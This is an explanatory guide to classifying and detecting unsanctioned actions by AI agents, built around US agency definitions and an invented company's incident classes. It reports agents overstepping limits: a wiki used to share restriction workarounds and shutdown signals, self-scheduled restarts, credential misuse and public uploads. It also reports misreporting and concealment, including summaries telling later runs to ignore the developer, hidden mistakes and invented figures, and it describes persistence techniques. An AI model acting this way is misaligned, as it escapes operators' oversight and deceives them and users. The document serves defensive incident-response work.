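# Incident classes for AI agents: defining, detecting and alerting on unsanctioned actions

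## What counts as an agent incident

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it use tools, for instance to run code, edit files, send messages or call online services. Organisations give agents multi-step work, such as repairing software or answering customers, and often leave them unsupervised for hours. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and sets its task and limits. Sometimes an agent does something its operator did not approve, such as installing a program that keeps running after the task, opening an account on a service, or writing to someone outside the company. Such an unsanctioned action may do damage, have little effect, or even help with the task. Whether it counts as an incident depends on the definition in use, and US federal agencies published theirs only in October 2026.

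In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and puts their own tally at over 80. A security vendor has some interest in the larger number, but there is also no shared rule for what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsettled questions: when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times.

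### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent only produces output, mostly text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command, open a file or post a message. The call names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model can then make another tool call, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer, the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it.

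Suppose the task is to repair a failed software build (the process that turns source code into a runnable program). The model issues a tool call to read the build log. The harness carries out the call and returns the log, which shows that a library is missing. The model then issues calls to edit the file that lists the libraries, run a new build, and read the new log. That makes four tool calls, and a difficult repair may take hundreds.

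The harness carries out every call under an account, which may belong to one agent, to many agents that share it, or to the employee who started the task. The computer or service that receives the call checks the account against its own list of permissions. It usually has no information about the task, so it handles a request to write a file the same way whether or not the file belongs to the repair. A single call can also contain a whole script, so one line in the harness's log can represent dozens of separate actions.

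### Ability, permission and approval

What an agent can technically do depends on the model's skill, the tools and network connections available to the agent, and any faults in the systems it connects to. Permission is set in an access-control system, which might let an account write to one folder but not read a particular database. Approval is a decision by a responsible person about a particular task. People confuse the three because they mostly coincide in ordinary software. A payroll program does what its programmers wrote, and its account has few permissions beyond those it needs. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so the three can differ in several ways, as these examples for the build-repair agent show.

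| Action | Technically able? | Account has permission? | Operator approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file that lists the libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a scheduled job that restarts the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch the missing library from a store closed to its account | No | No | Yes |
| Read payroll files through a fault in a server's access checks | Yes | No | No |

Fetching the library is legitimate work that stalls until somebody grants access. Reading the payroll files is the kind of event that security teams already look for. The scheduled job is harder to detect because the agent has permission to make the call but lacks approval. Access control blocks calls that lack permission and usually logs the refusal, but it lets this one through, and the log shows an ordinary success.

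Tighter permissions narrow this gap but don't close it. An agent that repairs builds has to run commands and write files, and on many systems an account that can do both can also schedule a job. Accounts also tend to keep their permissions for months, while an approval covers one afternoon's task. Much of any approval is also unwritten, since people who ask for a repaired build rarely think to add that the agent should not join the team chat.

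Government guidance also treats permission, approval and ability separately. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (2026), has a practice for each. One is to limit an agent's access to what the task needs, which concerns permission. Another is to give agents instructions that state the task's scope and bounds, which concerns approval. A third is to build controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, which concerns ability. Earlier that year, the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on agents that lists privilege risks and behaviour risks under different headings, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

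### Control incidents and near-misses

The October document comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's technical guidance. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's full text, which appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that the old one has in statute. An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent, whatever its capabilities.

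NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the task or maintain human oversight. The incident may occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

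In this definition, "implicit" means that an action can count as an incident even if the operator did not foresee it and forbid it in writing. "Significant" excludes the trivial departures that any long task produces, such as a temporary file in the wrong folder, but the definition sets no threshold, so each operator has to find its own. The definition does not depend on motive, so nobody has to establish whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own or had produced a clumsy solution to the task.

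"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was following a command that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or if it was responding to a hidden trigger that somebody deliberately built into the model. Such attacks do not count as the primary cause of a control incident, though some security practitioners dispute this exclusion. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review reduce the question to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

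That test is harder to apply when the operator has made a mistake. According to the TechRadar piece, Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on harness and operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. On a narrow reading, an agent that attacks a real company in such a test has done as it was told, because it was instructed to attack something. A wider reading, which counts the attack as an incident because nobody told the agent to attack a real company, fits better. The definition includes implicit limits, and NIST, NSA and CISA list among their examples of control incidents an agent exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration that human error introduced. The operator's error should then be recorded as a cause, and the event still counts as an incident.

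A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If the build-repair agent requests the scheduled job and the harness blocks the call, the event is a near-miss. It is useful to know about because the agent may make the same request again through a tool that the harness does not check.

Most other definitions of an AI incident, several of which Sidhu and colleagues compare, start from harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that an AI system has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act has a similar list for its "serious incident", and both definitions exclude near-misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts near harm as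 well as harm. One clause of California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, comes closest to the control incident. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly schedules its own restart meets none of these definitions unless something worse follows. The agencies' definition is more useful to an operator that wants to find out early, because it depends on whether the agent passed a limit, which the operator can check before any damage exists.

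The document is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The lawyers in the National Law Review expect the two definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation even though the document is voluntary.

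### The agent as source, the system as target

Most organisations already have a procedure for cybersecurity incidents and may be inclined to use it for agent events. The U.S. Code (2020) defines an incident, for federal information security, as an occurrence that (A) endangers, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or (B) violates, or imminently threatens to violate, law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

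According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both. The TechRadar piece lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that handles the country's public health insurance, among the outside parties that the laboratories' agents reached without authorisation. A breach of that portal is a cybersecurity incident for the agency, under limb (A), and a control incident for the laboratory that ran the agent, because nobody at the laboratory had authorised the action.

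A false tip to the police in Philadelphia is an example of a control incident that is not also a cybersecurity incident. According to the TechRadar piece, Anthropic said that one of its models had sent the fabricated tip on 18 July. No computer system was broken into, and no data leaked or disappeared, so nothing in the published account meets limb (A). The agencies also list unauthorised communication with outside parties among the control incidents that lie outside the cyber domain. Limb (B) leaves some doubt, because a lawyer could argue that a false police report breaks a law or the operator's acceptable use policy. But such a broad reading of the statute would make almost any misconduct involving a computer a cybersecurity incident, and the agencies plainly do not read it that way.

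NIST had been moving towards this separation for some months. In slides for a May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) listed different roles that AI can have in an incident and matched the existing working definition to the role of victim or target. NIST may now divide SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, along the same line. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

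### An invented company and its build-repair agent

A hypothetical company shows what applying the definitions involves. It runs 400 agents, which together make 2,000,000 tool calls a day. That averages 5,000 calls a day per agent, and about 23 calls a second across all the agents. A person reading one call every ten seconds could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 700 people to read every call.

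One of the 400 agents is assigned to repair a software build and does so. While doing so, it also makes one call that schedules a job to start the agent again every night, and another that registers the agent as a member of the development team's chat. Both calls succeed, because the account has permission to schedule jobs for builds and the chat service admits any company account on request. The company's security software checks for known malicious programs, refused requests and sign-ins from unusual places. It finds none of these, so no alert fires. The employee who set the task sees a working build and closes the ticket.

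Nobody told the agent to take either action, and both lie outside the implicit scope of a build repair. The scheduled job is more clearly "significant", because the agent will now run when the employee believes its work is over, which directly weakens human oversight. The chat membership is more debatable. It lets the agent read the team's conversations and take requests from people who never had the authority to give it work, but a lenient reviewer might call it merely untidy. Neither action is clearly a cybersecurity incident. The account had permission, no information has been lost or altered, and the invented company's acceptable use policy, written for employees, does not mention agents, so the security team has no reason to open a case.

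To catch the two calls, the company has to do four things. It has to classify unapproved scheduled jobs and unapproved registrations in advance as named kinds of event, each with a test that two reviewers would apply in the same way. It has to record what the agent did, under which account, and what somebody had approved, because without a record of approvals the calls look like routine work. It has to detect the two calls among 2,000,000, using rules that don't also flag thousands of harmless ones. And it has to alert a named person who can remove the job, preferably before it runs that night.

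## How to define incident classes

An incident class is a named category of event with a written test for membership, a default severity and an owner. The invented company needs one class for unapproved scheduled jobs and another for unapproved registrations. It should also define a few more before another incident happens, because afterwards the people who decide whether the event counts as an incident may be the same people who are accountable for it.

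### From boundaries to a class card

Defining incident classes starts with a list of boundaries, which are limits the operator would want to know an agent had crossed even if nothing broke. The invented company lists five: where and when its agents run, which keys and passwords they use, which services they join, where they send data outside the company, and how they communicate with one another. A company whose agents can buy things would add one for spending. To record what is allowed within each boundary, the company also starts an approval register, which lists each agent with the accounts, installations, destinations and other access that a responsible person has approved for it.

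The next step is to turn each boundary into a membership test, a short set of yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can answer from records. "The agent's account created a scheduled job that the register does not list" works well because any two reviewers would check it in the same two places. "The agent tried to escape oversight" works poorly because it depends on motive, and two reviewers could interpret the same log differently. If the records can't settle a question, the reviewer writes "unknown". If a class has many unknowns, a log needed to test for it is probably missing.

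Each class then gets a default severity and an owner. The default severity applies until somebody has investigated, and the owner decides doubtful cases and revises the test. The owner should be a role that one person holds at a time, because the security team and the team that runs the agents can easily each leave an agent event to the other. The company's card for data that leaves its systems looks like this.

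| Field | Entry on the invented company's card |
|---|---|
| Name | Unapproved external write |
| Boundary | Company data and agents' messages go only to destinations that somebody has approved |
| Membership test | Yes to all three: (1) Did an agent send data or text to a system outside the company? (2) Did that system publish, store or deliver it? (3) Was the destination missing from the agent's entry in the approval register at the time? |
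| Records needed | Tool-call log with full inputs, outbound network log, approval register, a copy of the destination page |
| Exclusion | Search terms and similar text that a site needs to answer a query and does not publish |
| Near-miss | The harness blocked the write, or the outside system refused it |
| Default severity | Medium, or high if the content includes customer data or passwords, or is meant for other agents |
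| Owner | Duty lead of the security team |
| Counting rule | Writes to one site by agents on the same task make one incident, with the number of writes in a field |
| Cause | "Unknown" at first; an investigator completes it within ten working days |
| Example inside | An agent posts a build log on a public site so that another agent can read it |
| Example outside | An agent sends the log to a supplier that the register lists |

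Last, the company tests its draft classes on past cases. It has hardly any of its own, so it has to use published ones, and the AI laboratories released many in 2026.

### Boundary, action, cause or harm

Some schemes classify events by something other than the boundary crossed. Suppose one of the company's agents cannot open a shared folder, so it uploads a customer spreadsheet to a public file-hosting site for another agent to fetch.

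If events are classified by action, this one is an upload. Detection software can easily recognise an upload in a tool-call log, but the company's agents upload files legitimately all day, and an agent that can't upload a file may paste its contents into a web form instead. If events are classified by cause, this one belongs under faulty shared folders, which is the most useful label for whoever has to prevent a repeat. But nobody knows the cause on the first day, and there may be several. Lawyers can use a classification by harm, the basis of the OECD and EU definitions, to determine whom to notify. In this case the harm depends on whether a stranger downloaded the spreadsheet, which the company may never find out.

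A reviewer with the log and the register can establish within minutes that customer data went to a destination nobody had approved, and the answer is the same whichever technique the agent used. Boundary classes depend entirely on the register, though, so if nobody has recorded any approvals, the test can't separate an incident from routine work. The company accepts this drawback and classifies incidents by the boundary crossed. Action, cause and harm are fields on the incident record, which the company fills in as the facts emerge.

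### What existing schemes record

Several research groups have published schemes for classifying agent incidents, each for different readers. The largest collection of cases is in *The Agent Incident Registry*, where Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They built the registry mainly for people who design safety tests for agents, and they acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products.

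They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. Each record needs a working link and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event, and they excluded 52 leads without such support. For each record, they separately coded who acted, how the event came to light and whether a real party suffered a consequence. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. This counts as realised harm. EchoLeak, a flaw through which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, counts only as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

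| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this share as a risk of deployment. As the table shows, it mostly depends on how many demonstrations the collection contains. One research website supplied 75 of the records, and the share rises to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources. The finding about tests is more solid. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases, consists entirely of attacks through planted instructions, so it doesn't cover the kind of failure in the table's second row, such as an agent scheduling its own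 restart.

The registry also maps its records to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its rankings of software security risks. Kumar and colleagues wrote a minimum standard of evidence for each.

| OWASP risk | Evidence the registry requires |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent's aims or actions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges |
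| Identity and privilege abuse | Somebody or something abuses credentials, delegation or inherited privileges |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plugin, package, model or update is hostile or compromised |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs by a path that should not have allowed it |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored content affects later reasoning or tool use |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody intercepts, forges or alters a message between agents |
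| Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope |

These risks describe mechanisms, and one event often involves several. The 451 records within OWASP's scope have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. The build-repair agent's scheduled job would count as tool misuse, and perhaps also as a rogue agent if the reviewer thinks an unsupervised restart is harmful. The list therefore works better as tags than as classes with one owner each.

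*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups for people investigating an incident after it happens. System factors are development choices that stay the same across uses, such as training data, the standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information that the agent met on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. For the uploaded spreadsheet, an investigator might record a harness that never checked destinations, a folder that the agent couldn't reach, and a poor decision about how to get round it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can overlap, and advise the analyst to choose whichever label leads to a useful fix. That makes sense for an investigation,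 but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether an event belongs to a class, because two people should apply that test in the same way.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), written mainly for security teams, draws on 23 experts to list 17 things that a report on a compromised agent should contain. Many come in pairs that record what the design allowed and what happened, such as the tools available and the tools used, or the autonomy intended and the autonomy exercised. The report should also trace the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task. Pustozerova and colleagues cover only attacks on agents, although they think their description of the agent could also serve for incidents that the AI caused. They advise making categories fine enough to keep relevant distinctions but coarse enough that each collects a reasonable number of reports.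 They worry that a rare combination could identify a company in published data. Operators have a simpler reason to avoid very narrow classes, because people can't learn to apply a class that comes up once in three years.

An operator can answer questions that outsiders can't. In the registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information on whether a safeguard held, and none shows what tool access the agent had. An operator can find both facts in its own systems if it records them.

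### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki, which documents how AI agents had filled DSEwiki with messages. Their best guess is that OpenAI was training or testing the agents on a timed task of looking things up on the web. The agents were supposed to only read the internet, but they found a way to use their read access to write to it.

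At first the agents posted lists of links useful for the task. Later they addressed one another directly, asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. Some posed as the wiki's moderators, tried to exploit faults in its software, or tried to predict the questions they would get next. Some set up regular signals to find out when they would be shut down. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies and told each other where to continue, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, which relays reporting by Reuters.

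The researchers came across the traces in late August. About half of the participants used names that referred to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from cloud servers of a kind that OpenAI uses. The researchers had only the posts and not the models' reasoning, which OpenAI holds, so their account of what the agents were trying to do is partly inference. They believe OpenAI employees had discovered the message board earlier, because the activity collapsed a day after that apparent discovery.

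Press counts of the posts range from 15,000 to 18,000, but these figures are compatible. The researchers' own figure is about 18,000 posts across several sites, most of them on DSEwiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 for DSEwiki alone, and Reuters reports "more than 15,000 edits". The posts carried 3,700 different self-given names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but a name does not necessarily correspond to one agent. Volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this lacked independent confirmation, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

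The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise news stories, shows why such a case needs a counting rule. The activity began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024 and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the case with a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the researchers think that different agents were responsible. Counting the entries gives three incidents, when there was only one, or perhaps two.

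OpenAI's own classification of the wiki episode seems to have affected when the public heard about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, described the Hugging Face attack at length. The company maintained that the wiki episode was unrelated and so did not belong in that account. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. On 5 September, the day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It treated the case as misalignment, meaning model behavior that developers did not intend, and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code OpenAI signed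 sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode does not fit neatly into either category.

So classifying the incident as a security breach would have set a deadline, and classifying it as misalignment did not. That may not be the whole explanation, since four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the internal inquiry met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The classification was also open to argument. Anyone may edit the wiki, so posting there was hard to call a break-in, but Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered some of the activity an attempted hack, which OpenAI disputed. The company's card for external writes avoids this argument. The answer to all three of its questions would have been yes from the first successful post in May. The second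 question is whether the outside system published the content, whatever the type of request, because these agents wrote through a channel meant for reading.

### Whether cause should decide the class

Security practitioners who dispute the US agencies' exclusion of prompt injection and other adversary-directed actions say it leaves deployers uncovered. A laboratory can choose much of what its agents read during a test, but a company's customer-service agent reads emails from strangers all day, so planted instructions may well be the more likely way for it to go wrong.

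The agencies could reply that such an event is a cybersecurity incident, for which guidance already exists. Researchers divide the field in much the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system, while Pustozerova and colleagues cover only those. The division makes sense because a security report needs details about the attacker that a report on a misbehaving model doesn't.

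Still, an operator that ignored every case with an adversary would miss more than half of the registry's cases of realised harm in which a generative AI system acted. Of those 81 cases, 44 came from attacks or attempted attacks in real use and 34 from failures with no adversary. The 44 include malicious add-ons and deliberate misuse as well as prompt injection, and the registry contains only published cases.

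One answer is to record what the reviewer observed in the class and have an investigator fill in the cause later, in a separate field. In EchoLeak, confidential data clearly went to an outsider, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the planted instructions from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The German wiki is a harder case. Suppose one agent there followed another agent's tip for getting round a restriction. This would be a control incident, because no adversary wrote the tip, but on the first day it would look exactly like prompt injection, and an analyst who applied the exclusion would close the case. Even with time and sources, Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

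The answer has weaknesses. Cause matters within the first hour, because an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page may be reaching other agents through it. The company therefore needs a provisional cause, and should involve its security team until somebody has ruled out planted text. Investigators also leave fields empty when they are busy, which is why the card has a deadline. Anyone who reports figures under the US definition has to give separate numbers for incidents that an adversary directed, those that nobody directed, and those of unknown cause. These burdens still seem lighter than deciding the cause before opening the case.

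OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for finding problems, accepts prompt-injected actions only if the planted text hijacks the agent at least 50 per cent of the time. That is a clear test for a weakness that somebody can try repeatedly, but it would not work for incidents, because a single leak counts even if nobody can reproduce it.

### Sorting OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains the standards it had promised, together with six reports of unexpected model behaviour. OpenAI stressed that these were individual cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The six reports are a good test of the invented company's five draft classes because nobody at the company chose them to fit.

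Two of the reports concern task summaries. When an agent's work exceeds the model's context window, the model writes a summary, and the harness restarts the model with that summary as its input. Whatever the model writes in the summary becomes part of its later instructions.

| What OpenAI reported | Class in the company's draft |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages | None |
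| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, put instructions into its summaries to hide mistakes from the user | None |
| A model used an exposed access key that it had found in public code, tried to sign up with temporary email addresses, and invented the figures it still couldn't get | Unapproved credential use; self-enrolment, at least as a near-miss; none for the invented figures |
| Models uploaded a data file and a photograph to public services to get round limits of their tools | Unapproved external write |
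| Models in separate training runs left one another messages in an internal software repository | Unapproved agent channel |
| Agents sharing work on a spreadsheet uploaded it to a public site so that the others could fetch it | Unapproved external write; unapproved agent channel |

The two summary cases show that the company forgot to set a boundary around which instructions its agents work under. The company therefore adds a sixth class, altered instructions, with this test: did an agent write text, for a later run of itself or for another agent, telling that run or agent to disregard the operator or conceal something from the user? A reviewer can answer this from stored summaries. The first report also shows how the cause field could be filled in wrongly. The model itself had written the line telling its restarted run to ignore the developer, but an analyst who saw only the restarted model's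 input would naturally suspect an outside attacker.

The second report raises the question of how to count incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring found such concealment in 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.27 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. At 2.15 per cent, an operator whose agents write 10,000 summaries a day would open 215 incidents daily if each affected summary counted as an incident. Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record, however many pieces it has. The company similarly extends the counting rule on its card, so that all affected summaries from one version of a model count as one incident, with a running total.

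When a case fits two classes, the company opens one record under the more severe class and tags it with the other. The spreadsheet case is primarily an external write because the file was exposed to the whole internet. According to Mediafax, a faulty file system helped cause it. OpenAI's expanded monitoring treats this kind of event as P0, the highest priority. It would also be high severity on the company's card, since the upload was meant for other agents.

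The invented earnings figures still don't belong to any class. The company could define one, since it can check the log to see whether the agent retrieved anything from the source it named. But AI models often give wrong answers with confident citations in ordinary work, and a class that included them all would probably contain more incidents than the other six combined. The company therefore notes the fabrication in the record of the credential incident and leaves other such errors to whoever checks the quality of its agents' work. An operator whose agents prepare financial accounts might reasonably decide to define a class for them.

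The reports also show that an incident record needs both the date of the action and the date of its discovery. OpenAI found the misuse of the access key ten days after it happened and the altered summaries after 22 days. One of the file uploads took place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date of discovery. Reviewers will sometimes have to apply a membership test using seven-month-old records and the approval register as it stood then.

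### Whether two analysts agree

A draft may be clear only to its author. To test it, the company gives 100 past events to two analysts, who must work separately and assign each event to one class or to none. In the registry, a second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly reported no measure of agreement.

The company's analysts agree on 85 of the 100 events. Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose each analyst put 60 events in no class and ten in each of four classes, while the other two classes did not come up. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have chosen "none" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the events, and the same class for another 4 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.04. The expected agreement is therefore 0.40. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the analysts covered:

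κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 events the estimate is rough, and its 95 per cent range is about 0.63 to 0.87 by a simple approximation.

The correction matters most when incidents are rare. If each analyst had flagged only five events out of 100, and just two of these were the same, they would agree on 94 events, but 92 of those would be events that neither flagged. Expected agreement would be 0.905 and kappa only about 0.37. The company should therefore include plenty of doubtful cases in its sample instead of drawing 100 calls at random from a day's 2,000,000.

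The 15 disagreements are more useful than the score. If most of them concern messages that agents left for each other on outside websites, the analysts disagree about whether to class these as external writes or agent channels, and the owners of those two classes need to write down which class takes precedence. The company then repeats the exercise with new events, because the analysts will remember the old ones.

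## Self-installation and self-enrolment as incident classes

The invented company has an incident class for each of the two unapproved calls its build-repair agent made. Self-installation is when an agent, without approval, puts itself or software that acts for it where it will persist or run again. Self-enrolment is when an agent, without approval, registers itself as a user, member, client or device of a system or service.

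These are working definitions. Neither class appears by name in the US agencies' definitions or among OWASP's ten risks. NIST, NSA and CISA come closer when they advise operators to identify, map and restrict "potential persistence mechanisms", the means by which an agent could remain on a system or return to it. That advice helps with prevention, but it doesn't include a test for whether an incident has already happened.

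### Why they need classes of their own

Self-installation and self-enrolment both keep an agent present when nobody has given it any work, for example through a nightly job or a chat membership.

Self-installation and self-enrolment also look like routine administration. Administrators schedule jobs and create accounts every day, and ordinary installers add background programs without asking. Security teams know the same techniques from human intruders, who use them to keep access after breaking in. But an agent that uses its own account and a standard command shows none of the other signs of a break-in.

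The access can also outlast the session, so the number of leftovers depends on both how often agents create them and how quickly somebody removes them. Suppose the invented company's 400 agents together create four unapproved registrations a week. Nobody looks for these, and they last 26 weeks on average before somebody happens to delete them. The total settles at the weekly rate of creation multiplied by the average lifetime in weeks, or 4 × 26 = 104. If the company removed each one within a day, the average would be at most 4 × 1/7, or about 0.6, even if the agents created them just as often. Incident records in both classes therefore need a removal date.

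The company keeps self-installation and self-enrolment as separate classes because different people have to clean up after them, although a single class for anything that persists would be simpler. A scheduled job runs on a computer that the company controls, so whoever runs the computer can delete it. An account exists on a service, and if somebody else owns that service, the company may have to ask them to remove it.

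### What counts as self-installation

An event is self-installation if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Did an agent place software, a schedule, a setting or a copy of itself on a system, or get a person or another agent to do so?
2. Does the thing start the agent, give it tools or do work for it?
3. Will it remain after the task unless somebody removes it?
4. Was it outside both the approval register and the written task at the time?

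Either the written task or the register can satisfy the last question, because many tasks legitimately need new software and nobody will register every library in advance.

Scheduled jobs and services are the most direct form of self-installation. A scheduled job starts a program at set times, and a service is a program that the computer keeps running in the background. Either can start an agent without a person asking.

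Agents can also install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, or extensions, which add functions to a program such as a browser or code editor. An extension usually loads whenever somebody opens the program, so it doesn't need its own schedule.

Many harnesses connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program called an MCP server provides tools to the model. An agent that can edit its harness's configuration file can add a server to it, and later runs will then start with tools that the operator never chose.

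A further copy of the agent is harder to define. Most companies reach a model through its provider's service, so their agents have no access to the model itself. A copy then means a second harness with the same instructions and the same key to the provider's service. An organisation that hosts its own model also has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. NIST, NSA and CISA advise particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model without monitoring. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, covers tests of simplified self-replication, in which an AI system has to copy itself across computers. These tests measure whether a model has some of the skills involved, so they give little evidence of how often an agent at work would try.

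### What counts as self-enrolment

For self-enrolment the company asks three questions:

1. Did an agent cause a system or service to list a new account, member, grant of access, client or device?
2. Can that agent, or another one, use the entry?
3. Was it outside both the approval register and the written task at the time?

None of the questions is about persistence, because registrations normally last until somebody cancels them. The second question covers an account in an invented person's name, as long as an agent can use the account.

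An agent may create a new account in the company's directory or at an outside service. Outside services usually require an email address, so the agent may create a mailbox first and end up with two new accounts. To join a channel or group, an agent normally needs only an account it already has. A chat channel lets the agent read messages and receive requests, while a group in the company's directory may also grant permissions. For example, an agent that joins a group called "release managers" might gain permission to publish software.

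OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, lets a person allow a program to act in their account at another service without giving it their password. The service gives the program a token, a string of characters that the program sends with each request. An agent working in an employee's browser could click the consent button itself. Its later requests may then appear under the employee's name, and the token may keep working after the employee changes their password.

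An agent may also register as a client or a device. A client is a program that a sign-in system recognises by its own identifier and secret, and a registered device is a machine on the system's list of known machines. Many companies apply fewer checks to known devices, so registering as one can weaken the controls on the agent's later actions.

The table gives the invented company's rules for all eight subtypes. They are a working judgement and would need adjusting to another company's systems.

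| Subtype | Approved form | Record it leaves | Approval to look for | Default severity |
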